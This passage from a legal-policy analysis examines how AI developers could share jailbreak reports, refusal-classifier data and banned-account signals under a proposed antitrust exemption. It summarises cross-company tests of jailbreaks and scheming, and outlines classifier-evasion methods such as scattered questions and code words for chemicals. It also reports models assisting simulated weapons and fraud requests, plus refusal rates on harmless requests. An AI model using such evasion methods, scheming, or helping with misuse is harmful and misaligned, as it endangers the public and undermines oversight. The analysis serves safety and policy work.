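| Jailbreaks and help with misuse | Both | Weapons or critical infrastructure for some requests, none for others |
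| Scheming, deception and sabotage | Both | Loss of oversight |
| Leaking information to expose wrongdoing | Anthropic | Loss of oversight, arguably |
| Following the developer's instructions over the user's | OpenAI | Loss of oversight, at a stretch |
| Inventing facts | OpenAI | None |
| Flattery and encouragement of delusions | Anthropic | None |
| Refusing harmless requests | Anthropic | None |
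| Spiritual or bizarre conversation | Anthropic | None |

For its main jailbreak test, OpenAI put 60 forbidden questions to the models in about 20 variations each. Both companies' reasoning models mostly resisted, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 complied more often. Claude scored slightly below OpenAI's reasoning models, but after checking the answers by hand, OpenAI attributed most of the gap to mistakes by its automatic grader. The failures it published concerned subjects such as promoting racism and deceiving a health inspector. Another jailbreak test involved no harm at all and checked whether a model acting as a maths tutor would give away the answer.

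OpenAI's tests for invented facts were even less related to catastrophic risk. Claude refused up to 70% of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini answered more of them and made more mistakes. The scheming tests were closer to the risks the bill addresses. OpenAI ran each of 13 simulated situations 100 times. Sonnet 4 and o3 had the lowest rates of scheming, but there was almost no difference overall between the two companies' models.

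Anthropic's misuse tests covered both catastrophic and ordinary harm. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped simulated users who wanted nuclear materials or plans for a terrorist attack, as well as those who wanted to buy stolen identities or make methamphetamine. In one conversation, GPT-4.1 recommended risky, high-fee investments for a retired widow who needed a steady income. Claude Opus 4 showed many of the same behaviours but resisted more.

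Anthropic also measured harm by category across both companies' models. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an automated investigator, probed each of the six models 50 times. It then scored the harmful answers and sorted them into 25 categories. The highest totals were for violence, fraud and hacking. Only three of the 25 categories (biological, chemical and nuclear hazards) clearly match the bill's item on weapons.

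These totals add up the severity of all the harmful answers, so many moderately harmful answers about fraud can produce a higher total than a few terrible ones about pathogens. The totals also depend on what the investigator chose to ask, so they don't show on which subject the models' safeguards were weakest. Still, Bowman and colleagues report that a few general kinds of pretext accounted for most of the failures, on subjects from bioweapons to lock picking. That fits the laboratory evidence that one weakness can lead to several kinds of harm.

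If a court treated the whole exercise as one action, the companies would struggle to show an exclusive purpose under the bill, because the tests for flattery and invented facts were too large a part of it to be insubstantial. Yet neither company learned anything resembling a rival's prices or plans from those tests, and anyone with an account could have run many of them.

Antitrust law may not be the main reason such exercises are rare. Bowman and colleagues expected close coordination to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing because it takes a lot of organising and experience with unfamiliar models. They thought publishing the tests themselves could be easier to scale. Publication also avoids most of the antitrust problem, since a company can publish a test without an agreement with a rival.

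### What the Frontier Model Forum's members already share

Members of the Frontier Model Forum have had a standing agreement to exchange safety information since March 2025. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* sets out what it covers:

- **Vulnerabilities:** flaws that compromise a model's safety, security or intended functionality, including jailbreaks and corrupted training data.
- **Threats:** attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them, including information about the attackers.
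- **Capabilities of concern:** abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with weapons, offensive hacking or acting autonomously.

Only the entry for capabilities sets a severity threshold. A jailbreak that Alder had demonstrated only on phishing would still be a flaw that compromises the model's safety, so a member could share it under the agreement's wording. However, the Forum describes the general aim as reducing risks to public safety and security, and its examples are weapons and advanced cyber threats.

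The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* (2026) reports that members have shared collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that the sharing arrangements protect intellectual property and ensure compliance with antitrust law. The Forum has also used the sharing agreement to develop guidance and test data for dual-use prompts that raise cyber or biological risks. It plans to try sharing with companies outside the Forum, starting with other frontier developers.

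This is good evidence that rivals can exchange jailbreak reports without an exemption, though it comes from the Forum itself, which doesn't disclose how many reports members exchanged or what their lawyers removed. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) still calls for clearer frameworks and legal protections to encourage sharing. But the discussions that Meserole said members had avoided were about distillation. Distillation raises harder antitrust questions than repairing a flaw, because countermeasures may involve deciding together which customers to refuse.

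### Alder's report and the vulnerability clause

The nerve agent result brings Alder's report within the bill's item on weapons if the model's help was substantial. The weakness and the fix fit better under subparagraph (F), which concerns vulnerability to unauthorised access.

Under the U.S. Senate text, such access includes unauthorised use, but the access must create a substantial risk of another listed consequence or benefit a covered nation. Someone who uses a jailbreak to get help with a nerve agent breaks the developer's rules, so the use is arguably unauthorised even if the account is genuine.

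Alder's lawyers would say that the covered risk is the vulnerability itself, because it lets users get help with weapons. Everything in the report is evidence about that one vulnerability. The phishing email and the sexual image show how broad it is, which Birch needs to know to repair it properly. This reading would make the whole report relate to a covered risk. It would also reduce Birch's legal risk, since closing the vulnerability for every subject would be a protected use of the information.

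A plaintiff would focus on the access. Use that produces a nerve agent recipe creates a listed risk, but use that produces a phishing email doesn't, so the plaintiff would argue that the phishing and image results concern something outside the bill. This reading follows the grammar closely, because the access has to create the risk. But it would remove only the questions and answers about phishing and sexual images, since the weakness, the affected models and the fix still concern a system that is open to dangerous use. Alder would then have to show that those questions and answers were an insubstantial part of its purpose.

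The plaintiff could also dispute that a jailbreak is unauthorised access. The bill's examples are stealing model weights, mass querying to copy a model, and tampering through malicious code or corrupted data, and a paying customer's cleverly worded request isn't obviously similar. But the definition covers "use" as well as "access", and "use" would add little if it applied only to people who had broken into the system, so Alder probably has the stronger argument.

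Suppose instead that Alder had tested the method only on phishing. Alder would need to show that the weakness also creates a substantial risk of a listed consequence. The research on shared refusal mechanisms would help, but a plaintiff could answer that many jailbreaks are narrow and that developers put stronger safeguards on weapons topics. A court would probably want a test of this method beyond phishing, and without one the report would most likely fall outside the bill.

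Alder might still qualify for the exemption. The bill's protected purposes include "identifying" and "testing" a covered risk, so Alder could send the phishing report to Birch and Cedar and ask them to help find out whether the method also gets models to help with weapons. That would be a sensible request, and the bill doesn't require the answer to be yes, but it would look like a pretext if nobody ran the tests.

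The bill therefore gives Alder a reason to test every new jailbreak on weapons questions before telling anyone about it. The testing has some value, but it delays the warning and may produce dangerous material that nobody needed. A small company without chemists or biologists might not be able to run these tests safely.

Phishing can also qualify through the part of the clause on covered nations, which doesn't require any other listed consequence. If a North Korean state group used Alder's method to write phishing emails, the report could qualify even though nobody had tested the method on weapons. The report probably couldn't qualify if an ordinary criminal gang sent the same emails.

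A court would probably ask for some evidence connecting the weakness to a covered nation before applying this part of the clause. The reference to the "potential" for vulnerability gives some support to a broader reading that covers every jailbreak, because a foreign government could use any of them. But that reading would make the requirement of a substantial risk in the other half of the clause almost redundant. Even if the court accepted it, Alder would have to prove that it sent the report almost entirely to deal with the threat from a covered nation, which would be hard if its records mentioned only ordinary fraud.

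### Results on unreleased models

Rivals learn little about a developer's plans from a jailbreak report on a model already on sale, because they can buy access and test the model themselves. But Alder, Birch and Cedar also promised, under clause 4, to exchange results on unreleased models. Those results can reveal what a model will be able to do, how strict its refusals will be and when it might be released.

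Test results can make a model's release date easy to guess. Anthropic says it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on Fable 5's cyber safeguards in the month before launch. A rival that saw the resulting burst of tests could have worked out that a release was near. If Birch sees from Alder's results that Alder's next model keeps failing biological weapons tests, it can infer that Alder will probably release it late.

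That knowledge can weaken competition even if nobody discusses prices. Birch might have planned to cut its price or release its model sooner because it expected a strong new model from Alder. Once it knows Alder has been delayed, it has less reason to do either, and customers pay more or wait longer. Felstead therefore expects work on unreleased models and confidential safety research to face more antitrust uncertainty than the 2025 exercise did.

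The Schiff-Banks bill excludes exchanges of price and cost information from its protection but doesn't mention launch dates or planned capabilities. Alder could therefore send Birch test results that reveal either one and keep the exemption, as long as the exchange served a covered purpose. The internal controls the bill requires can't make Birch's managers forget what they've learned about a competitor, and in a small company the head of safety may also help decide when to launch.

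Developers can get some of the safety benefit without this exchange. The Forum's 2026 brief describes developers giving government agencies preliminary findings from their internal red-teaming. An agency could then warn Birch about a weakness without revealing whose model had it. Alder can also check whether a model it already sells has the same weakness and, if so, report it from that model without mentioning the new one.

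## Refusal classifiers

Under clause 2 of their agreement, Alder, Birch and Cedar pool training data for refusal classifiers, along with the policies that define prohibited content. A developer chooses which subjects a classifier covers, which isn't possible for someone who discovers a jailbreak, so some parts of a classifier are already sorted by type of harm. Other parts work equally well against requests for help with romance scams or nerve agents.

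### How developers build and use a classifier

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how Anthropic built filters that check what users ask Claude and what Claude answers. The process has six steps:

1. The developer writes a policy, which Anthropic calls a constitution. For chemical weapons, it prohibits help with buying, purifying or mass-producing restricted chemicals. It also lists permitted subjects, such as common medicines and high-school chemistry, because a classifier that learns only what to block will block too much.
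2. A language model without safety training writes example requests and answers for each category. Other developers have people label thousands of examples by hand.
3. Software produces variations by translating and paraphrasing the examples and by wrapping them in known jailbreaks. Another model invents new attacks.
4. The developer trains a model to tell the harmful examples from the harmless ones, and adds a large pool of ordinary conversations to reduce false alarms.
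5. The trained classifier gives each new chat a score for how likely it is to contain prohibited content. Anthropic's filter for answers updates the score with every word or part of a word.
6. The developer sets a threshold. If the score goes above it, the system refuses the request, cuts the answer off, or sends the chat for a closer check.

Anthropic's weapons filters give one score for the whole policy, but a classifier can also score each category separately. Write *s*ₖ for a chat's score in category *k*, and *t*ₖ for that category's threshold. The usual rule is then:

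Block if *s*ₖ > *t*ₖ for at least one category *k*.

The system blocks a chat if any category score exceeds its threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.2 for chemical weapons and 0.8 for fraud. A chat that scores 0.3 for chemical weapons and 0.6 for fraud is blocked because of its weapons score, even though its fraud score is higher.

Sharma and colleagues tried many thresholds and kept those that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false alarms. Under one limit, the filters could add no more than 0.5 percentage points to the refusal rate on a public collection of longer conversations. Choosing a threshold is therefore partly a commercial decision about how many innocent customers to refuse.

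### Classifiers for weapons

Anthropic first tested a prototype that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, and about 183 people actively took part. The researchers estimated that participants spent more than 3,000 hours on it. No jailbreak got answers to all ten target questions, even at half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, a rate no company could impose on paying customers.

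A later version, for chemical weapons only, was practical. It refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts that used methods absent from its training, while Claude alone refused 14%. It raised the refusal rate on 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points, which Anthropic describes as not statistically significant, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. False alarms increased more noticeably on chemistry questions, so chemists and their students are affected more than other users. When the researchers applied the same methods to the broader weapons policy, the false alarm rate on live traffic was about 1.74%, which suggests that the rate depends on the policy's scope as well as the engineering.

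*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes the successor to the earlier design. Attackers had beaten that design by scattering pieces of a forbidden question through a long harmless text, or by having the model answer in code, such as calling chemicals "food flavorings". The new system reads each answer together with the question, which makes such codes easier to recognise.

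To reduce computing costs, the system works in two stages. A probe, a simple formula applied to Claude's internal numbers as it writes, checks every conversation with almost no extra computation. It passes about 5.5% of them to a full classifier, and a weighted average of the two scores determines whether the conversation is blocked. In a month-long trial on live traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of requests. Anthropic estimates that it adds about 1% to computing costs. Paid testers made about 198,000 attempts to break the system and found one serious weakness, which did not yield answers to all eight target questions.

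The new architecture explains only part of the fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05%. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design with their own settings, it refused 0.073% of traffic. The security results also depend on who did the testing. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, although they needed automated tools and considerable effort.

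Anthropic's nuclear classifier, reported in Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (21 August 2025), is narrower. Anthropic built it with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency responsible for the nuclear weapons stockpile. NNSA staff red-teamed Claude for a year, then gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish weapons development from questions about energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a classification level that let Anthropic's staff use it. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, and the NNSA checked its results on invented prompts because it couldn't look at users' conversations. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 of these prompts.

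The classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons prompts, raised no false alarms and classified 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Those figures imply that only about a quarter of the prompts, or roughly 80, were harmless. With so few, a classifier that wrongly flags 2% of harmless nuclear conversations would still raise no false alarms about one time in five. On live traffic, the classifier did wrongly flag conversations about news from the Middle East. A second tool, which reviews many flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless.

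### Classifiers that take the policy as an input

A conventional classifier infers its policy from labelled examples, so changing the policy means retraining it. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two freely downloadable models that instead take a written policy from the developer, along with the content to check, and return a judgement and their reasoning. The same model can apply a policy on biological weapons and then one on cheating in video games. OpenAI has since published a set of ready-made policies for these models on protecting teenagers (*Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens*).

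Despite this flexibility, OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better, especially on complex risks. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test that applied several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it was right under every policy. Gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, the larger model, passed in 46.3% of cases and OpenAI's internal equivalent in 52.2%. On two public moderation tests, the larger model had F1 scores of 82.9% and 79.3%, where the score reflects both missed cases and false alarms and 100% is perfect.

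Reasoning about a policy is also slow and takes a lot of computing power. In some recent launches, OpenAI used up to 16% of its total computing power for it. To reduce this, small classifiers pick out chats on sensitive subjects, and the reasoning model examines only those. OpenAI uses this two-step design for both biology and self-harm, so the same engineering already helps prevent both catastrophic and ordinary harm. Other designs are much faster. *Jev-Guard* (2026) describes a model that finds the relevant rule in an editable tree of policies. It judged 7,033 test cases with 93.72% accuracy, in an average of 58 milliseconds each, or 240 milliseconds including the search for the rule.

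Editing the policy doesn't always change what the classifier blocks. *LPG* (2026) tested this by taking unsafe examples and deleting only the rules that each one broke, so that the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B, a small general model, changed its verdict in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a model designed for this work, did so in only 36%. If Birch deleted the fraud rules from a shared classifier's policy, the classifier could still block most of the fraud.

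Classifiers that cover many subjects can also make frequent mistakes when users disguise their requests. MLCommons, a non-profit that develops AI benchmarks, has a draft jailbreak test with an automatic grader that judges answers in twelve hazard categories. The grader has a "false safe" rate of 17.1% and a "false unsafe" rate of 29.7%.

| Classifier | Subject | Detection | False alarms | Running cost |
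|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers, later version | Chemical weapons | Over 95% of new jailbreak attempts | 0.38 points more refusals on live traffic | 23.7% more computing |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | One serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts | At most 0.05% of live traffic | About 1% more computing |
| Nuclear classifier | Nuclear weapons | 94.8% of invented prompts | None in testing, some on live traffic | Not reported |
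| gpt-oss-safeguard, larger model | Any written policy | Right under all policies in 46.3% of cases | Included in the 46.3% | Up to 16% of all computing for OpenAI's internal equivalent |
| MLCommons jailbreak grader | Twelve hazards | 17.1% false safe rate | 29.7% false unsafe rate | Not reported |

These tests differ too much for the table to rank the classifiers. The MLCommons grader, for example, marks answers after a model has given them and doesn't protect a product. But the figures are consistent with OpenAI's advice to train a dedicated classifier for a complex risk. A company that follows that advice for weapons will have a separate weapons filter to share.

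### Catastrophic and ordinary harm in one taxonomy

Companies that pool training examples need common labels, which a hazard taxonomy supplies. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes the taxonomy that MLCommons uses, which has twelve categories grouped into physical hazards, non-physical hazards, and hazards that depend on context. None of these groups corresponds to catastrophic harm, and some categories include both catastrophic and ordinary harm.

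| MLCommons category | Examples | Position under the Schiff-Banks bill |
|---|---|---|
| Indiscriminate weapons | Nerve gas, anthrax, nuclear bombs, cluster munitions | Covered, except for conventional explosives |
| Violent crimes | Terrorism, genocide, assault, animal abuse | Outside, unless a listed weapon or critical infrastructure is involved |
| Non-violent crimes | Fraud, drug making, arson, hacking | Mostly outside, though some hacking may qualify |
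| Sex-related crimes | Trafficking, harassment, sharing intimate images without consent | Outside |
| Specialised advice | Medical, legal, financial or election advice without a disclaimer | Outside |

The other seven categories are child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, intellectual property, defamation, hate, privacy, and sexual content. All of them fall outside the bill.

The category for non-violent crimes causes the most trouble because an attack on a power grid's control system would carry the same label as a fake invoice. Alder couldn't extract the examples of serious hacking by searching for a category name, so someone would have to read the examples in that category and relabel them.

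The labels on answers may be even less informative. MLCommons tells its human reviewers to decide whether an answer breaks any rule, not which one. That is sensible for a safety benchmark, where breaking any rule makes an answer unsafe. Each test prompt has a category, but the answer to a prompt about violence might break the rule on privacy. If Alder labelled its data this way, it could sort the questions by harm more reliably than the answers.

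### The arithmetic of thresholds

Suppose Alder handles 10 million chats a day and has one classifier for weapons and another for fraud. Each catches 95% of the requests it should catch and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. One chat in a million is a genuine request for help with a weapon, and one in a thousand is a genuine request for help with fraud.

| Per day | Weapons | Fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine requests | 10 | 10,000 |
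| Genuine requests caught | 9 or 10 | 9,500 |
| False alarms | About 50,000 | About 50,000 |
| False alarms for each request caught | About 5,300 | About 5 |

Both classifiers have the same error rates, but weapons requests are much rarer than fraud requests, so a larger share of weapons alarms are false. If Alder blocks every chat that either classifier flags, it wrongly refuses about 5,300 chats for every weapons request it stops, and about five for every fraud request.

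Whether that is worthwhile depends on the harm. Let *p* be the probability that a chat is a genuine request, *M* the cost of letting such a request through, and *F* the cost of refusing an innocent user. Blocking makes sense when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which is the same as:

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If missing a weapons request is a million times as bad as a wrongful refusal, Alder should block any request with more than about a one-in-a-million chance of being a weapons request. If missing a fraud request is 20 times as bad, the threshold for fraud rises to about 5%. A classifier's raw score usually isn't a true probability, so developers set thresholds by testing, but the calculation shows why a company would choose a much stricter setting for weapons than for fraud.

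Alder can't simply apply its weapons setting to every category of harm. If it ran a classifier with a 0.5% false alarm rate for each of MLCommons' twelve categories, and the false alarms didn't overlap, it would wrongly flag about 600,000 chats a day.

Alder can reduce the burden by sending alarms to a second check. If that check cleared 99% of the false weapons alarms and kept 95% of the genuine ones, Alder would block about nine genuine weapons requests and 500 innocent ones. The second check helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Cunningham and colleagues found that the errors of their probe and a separate classifier were more independent than those of two separate classifiers, which is one reason the combination worked well.

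The right threshold also differs between companies. A threshold that suits Alder's users, who are the general public, might make Birch's product useless if Birch sells mainly to chemistry laboratories. Birch would have good engineering reasons to choose its own threshold even if antitrust law didn't exist.

### Which parts can be split by harm

| Part | Can companies split it by harm? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
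| Policy text | Yes | Each rule names its subject |
| Training examples | Mostly | Most have a subject, but a chat can break several rules |
| Thresholds | Yes, if each category has its own score | Alder can disclose the weapons threshold alone |
| Trained classifier | Sometimes | A weapons-only model stands alone, but a general model mixes subjects |
| Architecture | No | A two-stage filter works for any subject |
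| Training method | No | The steps are the same for any policy |
| Robustness techniques | Mostly not | Most disguises work on many subjects |

A weapons classifier needs harmless chemistry questions and ordinary conversations in its training data, or it will block similar ones. These examples belong with the weapons data, although they might seem unrelated to weapons if read separately.

Most robustness techniques, like jailbreak reports, can't be split into a part for catastrophic risk and a part for ordinary harm, because the same technique works against both. A method for detecting a question scattered through computer code will catch a question about phishing as readily as one about sarin. A few techniques are specific to one kind of harm, such as a list of code names that attackers have used for particular chemicals. Alder could send that list without revealing anything useful against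 fraud.

Anthropic's probe is unusual because it reads the internal activations of the model it protects. Birch therefore couldn't expect a probe built for Alder's model to work on a different one. Alder could instead give Birch the training examples and method to train its own probe. This would also be safer commercially, because Alder wouldn't have to reveal how its model works internally.

### Sharing a tool or agreeing what to refuse

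Alder can give Birch a classifier and let Birch decide what to block with it, or the two companies can agree to refuse the same requests. The software may be identical in both cases, but only the agreement keeps Birch from deciding on its own what its product refuses.

Companies compete on what their AI models refuse, among other things. Ghosh and colleagues note that sexual content may be wanted in one product and unacceptable in another, such as an app for children. They also expect some companies to be stricter than the MLCommons standard. A laboratory might choose Birch because it answers chemistry questions that Alder refuses, and a school might choose Alder because it refuses them. If all the companies adopted the same rules, both customers would lose that choice.

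Safeguards differ in strength as well as scope. FAR.AI reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) that the cost of reliably breaking the safeguards varied more than a hundredfold among four leading models. A shared classifier could help companies with weaker safeguards catch up, which matters because an attacker can use whichever model is easiest to break. The companies don't need to agree on which requests to refuse to get this benefit.

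There is a reasonable argument for going further on weapons. If strict filters annoy chemists, a company may relax its own to win customers, and its rivals may feel they have to follow. An agreement would prevent this, and few legitimate customers want detailed help with nerve agents. The argument is weaker for ordinary harm, where the line between abuse and legitimate use is less clear and customers have more to lose. A shared rule against fraud might stop a bank from generating simulated phishing emails to train its staff.

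Existing projects have let each company decide whether and how to use shared safeguards. OpenAI says developers decide how, if at all, to use its classifier's conclusions. Anthropic said it would share its approach to the nuclear classifier with the Frontier Model Forum so that others could build similar safeguards "if they choose". Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* distinguishes sharing technical information from coordinating on what AI can do or when companies release it, and advises companies to keep making their own decisions.

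Clause 2 could fall on either side of this line. Alder, Birch and Cedar are sharing a tool if each can edit the policies, set its own thresholds and stop using the classifier without telling the others, but they are agreeing on refusals if the clause requires each company to enforce the pooled policies. Default settings are less clear, since all three might leave them unchanged out of convenience, and a plaintiff could present the result as a hidden agreement. Records showing that each company tested the thresholds on its own traffic would be a good answer to that claim.

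### What the bill would protect in clause 2

The weapons policy, the weapons examples and a classifier trained on them fit the Schiff-Banks bill well because they all relate to a covered risk and count as information or assistance. Alder could also tell Birch which weapons threshold it uses, as long as it does so almost entirely to reduce that risk.

The harmless examples give a plaintiff a slightly stronger argument. They reduce wrongful refusals, which makes a product more attractive, and the plaintiff could call that a commercial benefit. A court would probably reject this argument, because companies can't use a weapons filter that blocks half their customers.

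The bill doesn't cover the fraud policy or the fraud examples. Unlike the phishing result in Alder's jailbreak report, a rule against fake invoices isn't evidence of a weakness that also exposes weapons information. If the companies pooled an equal number of examples for each MLCommons category, weapons would make up a twelfth of the pool. A court that treated the whole pool as one action would be unlikely to find the other eleven-twelfths insubstantial. The companies can avoid this by keeping the weapons examples in a separate pool, which is much less of a burden than cutting up a jailbreak report.

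Architecture, training methods and robustness techniques qualify for the exemption if Alder shares them to improve weapons filters. Birch, the recipient, would have difficulty with the internal controls that the U.S. Senate text requires. It can keep a weapons classifier on a restricted server, but it can't easily stop its engineers from reusing the classifier's two-stage design when they next work on fraud. Restricting access to documents and code might satisfy the requirement, but this would be uncertain until a court ruled.

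These controls don't apply to the methods Anthropic has already published for both generations of its weapons classifiers. But Sharma and colleagues left out some details to protect the system's security, and those are the details companies would most want to exchange in private.

An agreement to refuse the same requests isn't an exchange of information or assistance, so it would have to qualify under the bill's other protection, which covers agreements that delay or limit AI. That protection extends to limits on "use", which can reasonably include a rule that no customer may use the models for help with nerve agents. The wording isn't restricted to holding back whole systems, although a plaintiff could argue that Congress had that in mind rather than filtering individual answers. An agreement to refuse fraud requests wouldn't qualify on either reading, because it doesn't reduce a covered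 risk.

The bill's notice requirement would be awkward for companies that agreed on a common refusal policy, because refusal policies change often. OpenAI says it frequently launches models with strict policies and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks. The companies would probably need to file a new notice each time they extended the common policy to another kind of request, while companies that shared only the classifier could change their own rules without filing anything.

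## Misuse detection methods and account signals

Under clause 3 of their agreement, Alder, Birch and Cedar share signals about accounts they have banned. A classifier assesses one conversation at a time, but a ban often depends on a pattern across many conversations and several accounts. The shared signals concern particular customers, some of whom will turn out to have done nothing wrong.

### From chat logs to a warning

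An investigation usually goes through five steps:

1. Software flags suspicious activity. The flag may be a classifier's alarm, or a model may summarise what an account has been doing and leave out personal details, so that staff don't have to read everyone's chats.
2. Analysts look for other accounts that the same people control, for example because they share a payment card or an internet address.
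3. An investigator reads the relevant chats and looks for outside evidence, such as social media posts containing text the model wrote.
4. The company bans the accounts and adjusts its safeguards.
5. It passes what it has learned to other companies or to the authorities.

Anthropic used automated safeguards and human investigation to find 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes linking accounts by comparing internet addresses, technical details of requests and the infrastructure behind them. In some cases, other companies confirmed that they had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

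Human review matters because many suspicious requests look ordinary. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) described a "gray zone" of requests that may be innocent or abusive depending on context, such as translating text, changing code or building a website.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts that OpenAI banned. Their users wrote in Chinese and hid their location because OpenAI doesn't allow access from China. One group had uploaded work reports describing its strategy. OpenAI concluded that its members probably worked for a private Chinese company with provincial government clients. OpenAI couldn't establish which institution the other group's users belonged to.

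### Methods and signals

A method is a way of detecting abuse, such as looking for accounts that send the same template from many addresses. A signal identifies who or what a company detected, such as a particular payment card or address.

Most misuse detection methods work on any kind of harm, as a classifier's robustness techniques do, so companies can't split them into a catastrophic part and an ordinary part. But a method doesn't have to contain any customer's details, and Birch can use Alder's method without treating any particular customer differently. An account signal concerns a specific account, so companies can in principle sort signals by type of harm, but only after somebody has found out what the account was used for.

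*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, makes the most specific proposal for sharing signals. It recommends that companies exchange four types of signals to catch foreign firms copying their models.

| Signal | Example | Why it might mislead Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Account indicators | Payment card, email address, age of the account | The card or account may be stolen |
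| Network origins | Internet address, use of an anonymising service | Many unrelated customers may share it |
| Behaviour patterns | The same template sent from many accounts | Legitimate businesses also automate their requests |
| Hashed prompts | A short code computed from the text of a prompt | An innocent user may have sent the same text |

Hashing lets Alder and Birch discover that they received the same prompt without showing each other the text. CNAS takes the idea from the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, whose members share hashes of terrorist content so they can remove it quickly. Hashing also helps with the Stored Communications Act, which restricts companies from disclosing customers' messages and records. CNAS considers it unsettled how the Act's exceptions apply to this kind of sharing. The Schiff-Banks bill wouldn't settle that, because it exempts companies only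 from antitrust law.

None of the four signals reveals the type of harm. An internet address looks the same whether its user wants malware or something harmless, and a hash is designed to conceal the subject. Alder would have to add a label for the type of harm, and that label would be no more reliable than Alder's investigation.

Some accounts have no single correct label because different kinds of users share them. CNAS describes businesses that resell unauthorised access to American models, including one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Resellers mix coding and translation requests with attempts to copy a model. In December 2024, Microsoft sued the operators of a service that had resold stolen access for making sexual deepfakes. A warning about one reseller's account might therefore concern a foreign AI company, a maker of abusive images and a student seeking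 a cheap translation.

### What the threat reports contain

OpenAI's published cases are mostly influence operations, in which people conceal who they are to sway public opinion. The June 2025 edition of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* lists ten cases: five influence operations, two hacking operations, one scam, one fake-employment scheme, and one that combined influence with social engineering (tricking people into giving something away). *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) lists four influence operations, three scams and one case of "virtual targeting". Adding the two influence operations from June 2026 gives 20 cases, including 11 influence operations and four scams. OpenAI listed none of the 20 under weapons.

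These are selected case studies, so they don't show how common each type of misuse is. OpenAI disrupted and reported over 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, but that figure combines scams, hacking, influence operations and abuses by authoritarian governments. Anthropic's 832 accounts all involved cyber misuse. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), 67.3% of them, or about 560, used AI for malware and other offensive tools. None of these figures measures the share of all banned accounts that belonged to fraudsters or to people seeking weapons.

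Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) divides its cases from December 2025 to August 2026 into seven areas. Anthropic warns that it chose notable rather than typical cases. Few of the areas fit neatly within the risks the bill covers.

| Anthropic's area | Position under the Schiff-Banks bill |
|---|---|
| Cyber operations | Covered if AI substantially helps with an offensive cyber weapon or seriously threatens critical infrastructure |
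| Biological misuse | Covered if AI substantially helps with a weapon |
| Distillation | Covered if a covered nation is behind it |
| Influence operations | Outside, unless linked to a covered nation |
| Surveillance | Outside, unless linked to a covered nation |
| Scams and fraud | Outside, unless linked to a covered nation |
| Conventional weapons | Outside, unless linked to a covered nation |

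The exemption can cover even minor misuse if it is linked to a covered nation, because the vulnerability clause in the U.S. Senate text sets no minimum level of harm in that case. One of the two Chinese groups OpenAI identified wrote posts blaming data centres for high electricity bills, and hardly anyone seems to have engaged with them. The exemption could still cover a warning about that group, because it used a service closed to it and apparently worked for Chinese officials. It wouldn't cover a warning about a criminal with no such link who had emptied hundreds of pensioners' bank accounts.

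One actor's misuse can fall into more than one of these categories. Anthropic describes a French-speaking hacker, apparently an affiliate of the ShinyHunters extortion group, who searched 1.8 million Android apps for passwords and access keys. The hacker used the results to break into companies and also ran an online shop for stolen payment cards. The card shop is ordinary fraud, but the hacking tools might count as an offensive cyber weapon. Others in the group claimed they could control electric car chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers, which begins to resemble a threat to critical infrastructure.

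Governments also use criminals' methods. Anthropic found a Russian espionage operation that targeted more than 20 organisations and stole passwords with phishing pages and fake software updates. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a fraudulent employment scheme from North Korea. The second group in OpenAI's June 2026 report wrote propaganda and asked for help designing a system to monitor people on social media.

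In these examples, the same actors or methods link fraud, hacking, espionage and propaganda, but no example links a scam to a biological or nuclear weapon. The evidence that a suspected fraudster may turn out to pose a covered risk is therefore much stronger for cyber weapons than for weapons that could kill thousands of people.

### What Alder knows when it sends a signal

Suppose Alder finds 40 accounts paid for with the same stolen card. Their users have asked for translations of affectionate messages, a simple website and a few code changes. It looks like a romance scam, and on Tuesday Alder sends the card's details to Birch and Cedar. On Friday, Birch replies that the same card paid for accounts whose users wanted malware to disable a water utility.

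Alder couldn't have known this on Tuesday, and finding it out is a major reason to share signals. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) observes that threat actors may use different models at different stages of their work, so each company may see only a part that looks harmless.

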